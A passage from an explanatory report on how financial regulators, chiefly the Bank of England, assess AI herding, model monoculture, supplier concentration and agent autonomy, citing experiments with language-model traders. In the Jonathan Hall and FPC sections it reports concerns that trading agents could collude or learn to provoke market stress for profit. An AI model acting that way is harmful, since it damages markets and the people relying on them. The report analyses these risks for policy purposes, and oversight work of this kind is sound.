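The remaining channel is cyberattacks. AI can help criminals find weaknesses and help banks detect intruders, so the FPC considered its overall effect uncertain. A flaw in a widely used model could expose many large firms to attack at once. The FPC's concern about monoculture therefore applies here too, although the harm comes from an attacker rather than from firms making the same trade.

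### Jonathan Hall and the "wait-and-see" charge

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, has focused on trading. In a speech at the University of Exeter in May 2024, he described "deep trading agents", AI systems that trade with some independence and that human traders may not fully understand. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that they might collude or worsen volatility, and called for rigorous testing. Hall thought a market of such agents might absorb information faster than a market of people, but be less resilient to shocks.

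Some of these dangers can arise without a monoculture. Different models at different firms can learn to collude, a form of the algorithmic coordination that Gensler and Bailey described. The FPC added that an agent might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely. Greater variety among models would reduce herding but not remove either problem, so tests of how models behave together are needed.

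In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but that herding could become one, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. "I think our job at the moment is to monitor," he said. If the Bank became concerned, it would usually speak first to the firms involved and then to other regulators.

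The committee afterwards accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in a letter that the committee published in April 2026. The Bank said it was running scenario analysis and simulations, and that its testing would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Both sides had a point. Few regulators were collecting data on AI-related herding, let alone simulating it, and the Bank was doing both. But it was still studying the problem and had not introduced a rule aimed at AI herding. That was reasonable while firms made little use of AI agents in important functions. It becomes riskier if firms adopt them faster than the Bank can finish its tests.

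The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched one of these tests, Project Logos, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in June 2026. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will build a simulated market in which large language models act as portfolio managers. They will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that strengthen or weaken correlation. They also plan to examine behavior under stress and test interventions.

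The comparison provides a baseline for judging how far AI raises correlation. But fixed rules are only a rough substitute for human managers. The result may also depend on how many different base models the researchers include, since ten copies of one model will probably agree more than ten models from different developers. The project was still under way in late November 2026 and had not reported results.

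### AI agents and other risks in 2026

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave its fullest public warning about AI agents in June 2026. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she told a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal, that AI was changing cyber risk, markets and payments, and that central banks had to adapt quickly. She warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

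Breeden doubted that existing safeguards would be enough. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. The Bank is exploring a "kill switch" that would stop AI trading in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

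A kill switch could stop a malfunctioning agent before it did much damage. It would work less well against herding, because regulators would have to shut down many agents at once, including any willing to buy while others sold. With fewer buyers, prices could fall further. To avoid this, a regulator would need to know which agents were causing the selling and which were buying.

The Bank's most urgent warnings in 2026 have been about cyberattacks. According to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026), the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* found "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational vulnerabilities". UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, said frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks, leaving firms less time to repair weaknesses. The Bank was also preparing a consultation on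 how firms manage these risks.

In remarks the Bank published on November 9, Andrew Bailey also warned that investment in AI could threaten financial stability if returns disappointed or the public lost trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). His warning resembles Gensler's recent concern about a bubble.

The Bank has continued to warn about herding, mostly as a danger that would grow with the use of agents. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy and sell. Later that month the FPC extended the concern from trading to bank deposits. It found that widespread use of agents could speed up movements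 of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent worked as intended.

If millions of customers let AI agents move their savings to whichever bank looks safest or pays the most, the agents could all react to the same news about one bank. That bank could then lose its deposits within hours, even if each agent serves its owner well. Gensler and Bailey raised much the same possibility when they warned about customers with similar chatbots.

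The FPC judged that agents still played only a limited part in the financial system's most important functions. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority and independence. Firms would also need to establish which agent had started a transaction, whom it represented and what its owner had allowed it to do. Records of this could help regulators investigate herding, especially if they also identified the base model behind each agent.

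## Where the regulators disagree, and what the evidence shows

Gensler, FSOC, the FSB, the IMF and the Bank of England mostly agree on what could go wrong with AI in finance. They differ on how much attention herding deserves and what to do about it.

| | Names herding? | Stresses most | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensler at the SEC | Yes | Dependence on a few base models or data aggregators | System-wide policy across regulators, but no specific rule |
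| FSOC | In 2024 only | Weaknesses inside firms in 2023; benefits of AI since 2025 | Monitoring; since 2025, also fewer barriers to adoption |
| FSB | Yes, as "market correlations" | Four unranked vulnerabilities, and the lack of data on them | Better data; 12 voluntary practices for firms |
| IMF | Yes | Faster trading and sharper price swings under stress | Circuit breakers, margin reviews, more disclosure |
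| Bank of England | Yes | Cyberattacks in 2026, with growing concern about AI agents | Oversight of critical suppliers, simulations, perhaps a kill switch |

### Do shared models lead to the same decisions?

An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists gives some reason for optimism. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee had language models repeat a herding study that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 professionals from London financial institutions. Participants take turns trading an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70 percent of the time. Hansen and Lee call a trader rational if they buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. A trader who herds ignores the signal and does what most earlier traders did.

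Hansen and Lee averaged the results from four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. In a version of the game where ignoring the signal is never profitable, the models made rational decisions 61 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. In another version, the price adjusts slowly, so a run of purchases can contain information not yet in the price, and herding is sometimes profitable. In this version, the models followed their signals in 97 percent of decisions, compared with 51 percent for people. They never herded, although herding would have been profitable in more than a third of cases.

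The models acted independently partly by mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset using only their own signal. One model with a bad signal bought at 15.52, calculating that a 30 percent chance of 100 was worth 30. But the price was low because other traders with bad signals had already sold, and by the study's formula the asset was worth only about 7.

When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions in the slow-price version. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Firms will want profitable models, so the models they use may herd more than these did by default.

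Hansen and Lee also studied a narrower kind of herding than the one Gensler fears, and explicitly left monoculture aside. Each trader in their game had a separate signal, so traders who followed their signals often disagreed. In Gensler's scenario, thousands of firms get the same signal from one data aggregator, so models that act on their own information will all make the same trades without copying one another. The experiment is evidence that AI might reduce panics in which traders imitate one another, but it provides little evidence about what happens when firms share the same error.

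One of Hansen and Lee's side tests comes closer to Gensler's concern. They made red the good signal and green the bad one, the reverse of the usual Western association, and Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way in every decision. In a market made up of its copies, every trader would have made the same mistake. Claude 3.7 traded much as before, which suggests that better models will avoid this particular error. But all four models are now several generations old, and newer ones may share errors that nobody has tested for yet.

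Liu, discussing the study in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, pointed out that AI could increase or reduce herding, and that herding can help or harm stability. For example, depositors who all leave an insolvent bank may be imposing useful discipline.

The economists Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann are more pessimistic in their theoretical work. As Hansen and Lee summarize it, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that widespread use of AI may make firms' models more alike, and that AI's speed will probably make future crises more intense. Speed could have this effect even if no model is wrong. When investors expect others to sell, the first to sell gets the best price, so firms whose AI systems work this out in seconds all have good reason to sell immediately.

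Seung Jung Lee, who co-wrote the herding experiment, has since worked on the theory of monoculture. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a population of AI agents that share a foundation model. They prove that the average loss in the worst cases has a floor, which adding more agents cannot lower. This generalizes the earlier illustration of how shared errors limit diversification's benefits. But their numbers are illustrative, so the paper does not show whether the floor is high enough to matter. They describe fitting the model to real markets as the central open problem.

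*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives some idea of how much models' errors overlap. It tested agents on 50 forecasting questions and found an error correlation of 0.68 among agents running the same model. Ten of these agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a market, they were right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent.

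The errors of agents running different models still had a correlation of 0.40, so ten such agents would be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters. With these figures, the formula used earlier implies that moving all ten to one model would raise the variance of their average error by about 56 percent. That increase is substantial but far smaller than the eightyfold rise that follows if errors start out unrelated. The experiment had no human forecasters, so it does not show whether the correlation between people's errors is below 0.40.

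Correlated trading can also be useful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with language-model traders, a market maker and traders who act at random. As models from any of three families replaced the random traders, prices moved closer to the asset's true value, because the models all had a rough measure of how far the price was from that value and traded to close the gap. But random traders are an easy standard to beat, and the result depends on the models' shared information being correct. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes another test in which traders read the same misleading commentary and mispriced the asset together, with more capable models acting more alike.

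Other simulations are less encouraging about how well these markets work. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language models trading with one another settled on the competitive price less reliably than people do, with large differences between model families. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concluded that it is hard to predict whether a market of such traders will produce a bubble. The differences between families make herding somewhat less worrying, since a mixture of models will not always trade the same way, but they also mean that a regulator cannot assume that results from one model apply to another.

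Experts disagreed about this at a conference in May, according to the transcript of the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT research fellow, presented a simulation in which markets began to move in step once AI accounted for only about 6 percent of them. This happened because each AI could watch the whole market and adapt at once. Kedrosky described the work as purely experimental, and the 6 percent figure is not an estimate for any real market.

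He gave prediction markets as an early example. Bettors overestimated the chance that a politician would say particular words at a press conference, so anyone who always bet "no" could profit. About two hours after the *Wall Street Journal* reported this, automated traders were all betting "no" and the opportunity had gone. This was herding, and it would have been harmful if the newspaper had been wrong, but in this case it corrected a mispricing.

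Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, replied that AI might make trading signals more varied. One online marketplace offers fund managers more than 4,000 datasets, and two managers with the same algorithm will get different signals if they feed it different data. This objection to Gensler's claim is stronger for investment funds than for mortgage lenders, which have less reason to differ from their rivals.

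Thousands of datasets can also have the same gap. Foucault and his co-authors found that US stock analysts had become better at forecasting the near future and worse at forecasting several years ahead, and they connect this to the rise of these new kinds of data. Gensler and Bailey had a similar worry about data that do not cover a full financial cycle.

### How concentrated are the suppliers?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey UK financial firms about AI every two years. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest providers in each category accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44 percent of model providers and 33 percent of data providers. In the 2026 survey, the top three had 79 percent of cloud and computing relationships, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are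 AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Cloud concentration was high in both years, but the rise from 73 to 79 percent may not be a real trend because the category and the firms that answered differed slightly.

Cloud concentration is mainly evidence of a risk of outages, not of herding. Two banks that run the same model may misprice the same loans even if they use different cloud companies, and sharing a cloud company doesn't prevent banks from running models that make opposite trades. Gensler's herding argument depends on concentration in models and data, which is much lower.

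Data suppliers were the least concentrated of the three groups in 2024, but this is only weak evidence against his mortgage example, because the 33 percent covers every kind of data that UK firms buy for AI. One company could dominate US mortgage records even if many sellers shared the wider data market.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* has more recent figures on models, from a worldwide survey. In it, 76 percent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's and 35 percent Anthropic's, which is close to Gensler's prediction of two or three dominant base models. These figures are shares of firms, so they cannot be compared with the 44 percent in the UK survey, which is a share of supplier relationships. The three shares add up to 168 percent, so at least a third of the firms must have used models from more than one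 of the three companies, which is less dependence on a single model than Gensler expected.

Market share is also an imperfect guide to herding. Only one of Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 failed Hansen and Lee's color test, although a count of suppliers would treat them as one model because they come from the same developer. In the prediction-market experiment, models from different developers made many of the same errors, so they were less independent than such a count would suggest.

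UK financial firms increasingly depend on outside suppliers, which provided 39 percent of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the outside share of the systems firms consider most important rose from 35 to 53 percent in two years. Only 24 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77 percent for those they built.

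Generative AI made up 56 percent of reported systems in 2026, compared with 17 percent of uses for foundation models two years earlier. The categories differ, but the 2026 figure is hard to reconcile with Gensler's estimate that 80 or 90 percent of the AI in finance is still older machine learning. He may be giving more weight to trading and credit models than to the office assistants included in a count of systems. In the UK, the largest area of use was operations and IT, and the most common agents were for coding and general productivity. Banks that use the same model to summarize meetings are unlikely to sell the same bonds as a result.

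The UK Treasury has designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as its first critical third parties. Regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, explained that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system." OpenAI, the most widely used model provider in CCAF's survey, is not on the list.

### Does AI decide trades yet?

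AI agents rarely decide trades at the UK firms that answered the 2026 survey. The Bank and the FCA received 196 responses, 105 of them to the full survey, which asked detailed questions about agents. Of those 105 firms, 80 percent used agents to support human decisions, 46 percent had agents that could act within set rules, and 22 percent had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to have agents executing trades within a year.

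Large American firms, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, are also cautious and do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a *Financial Times* report.

The firms reported on themselves, and the Bank and the FCA presented the results as evidence about the participants only. The share of firms using AI is also a poor guide to the share of trading that involves it, since two large banks can trade more than fifty small advisers. AI use is uneven, with ten firms accounting for 43 percent of all the systems in the survey. So the 9 percent of firms that might soon use agents for trading cannot be compared with the 6 percent of the market in Kedrosky's simulation. The questions about agents also leave out older trading algorithms, which have placed orders without human approval for many years.

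Low autonomy is most reassuring about the dangers the Bank of England has emphasized in 2026, such as trading agents that react to one another faster than people can intervene. For now, some institutions also restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts, and Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered these restrictions. If the restrictions last, they would make it harder for agents to empty a bank of its deposits within hours.

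The low autonomy of AI agents does much less to answer Gensler's warning. In his mortgage example, people can approve every loan and the danger remains if they all trust the same wrong estimate of how many borrowers will default. The 80 percent of firms that use agents for decision support are therefore more relevant to his argument than the 2 percent whose agents have broad autonomy. The risk he describes depends on how often staff reject a model's advice, and whether staff at different firms reject it for different reasons.

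### Are rules for individual firms enough?

Gensler thought existing rules were not enough. The usual reply is that they already cover much of the risk, and this is right for several kinds of risk. In 2023 the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority introduced principles for managing model risk that were designed with AI in mind but apply to banks' models whatever the technology, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). A bank that followed such principles well could have caught Claude 3.5's color error by changing the labels in a test. Good controls at each firm also reduce the danger from cyberattacks, which UK firms now consider the most serious systemic threat from AI. In the 2026 survey, 57 percent of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80 percent expected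 it to be high or severe within three years.

But firms are finding these rules hard to apply. Fifty-four percent of respondents had trouble applying model risk principles to models from outside suppliers, and 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Only about half reported monitoring their AI systems continuously. Supervisors could improve matters a good deal by enforcing the existing rules before writing new ones.

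Even if every firm complied perfectly, their models could still make correlated errors, which a firm cannot detect by validating only its own model. A validator examining one agent in the prediction-market experiment would have found it 70 percent accurate and might reasonably have approved it.

The same difficulty affects a remedy proposed by Hariom Tatsat, a director at Barclays. Speaking personally at the Atlanta Fed conference, he advised firms to use models from several vendors for important decisions. Suppose there are three equally good models with unrelated errors, and a third of banks use each. If every bank switches to averaging all three, the variance of each bank's error falls by two-thirds, so every bank is right to switch. But the variance of the average error across all banks stays the same. The banks also now all hold the same view, so when they want to sell, none of them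 will want to buy.

If every bank had started with the same model, switching to three would have helped the whole system as well as each bank. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because different models share many errors. Whether Tatsat's advice reduces herding depends on what other banks are doing. A bank cannot know this, and its supervisor may not have checked.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that monitoring cannot remove the common risk, so policymakers should limit dependence on any single foundation model before trouble starts. The experiments do not yet justify a strict limit. Based on the prediction-market figures, replacing one shared model with ten different ones would help only modestly, and a limit could force some firms to use a less accurate model. Nobody has weighed that loss of accuracy against the benefit using data from real lenders or funds.

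Regulators can collect such data without first deciding who is right. They could ask firms which base model and version they use for each important decision. For lending, a supervisor could also send every bank the same set of invented borrowers and compare the banks' predictions of who will default. If the predictions all moved together when the supervisor changed one detail, such as the region, the banks' models might share the kind of error in Gensler's mortgage example. The supervisor could detect this even if the models came from different suppliers and nobody could explain how they worked.
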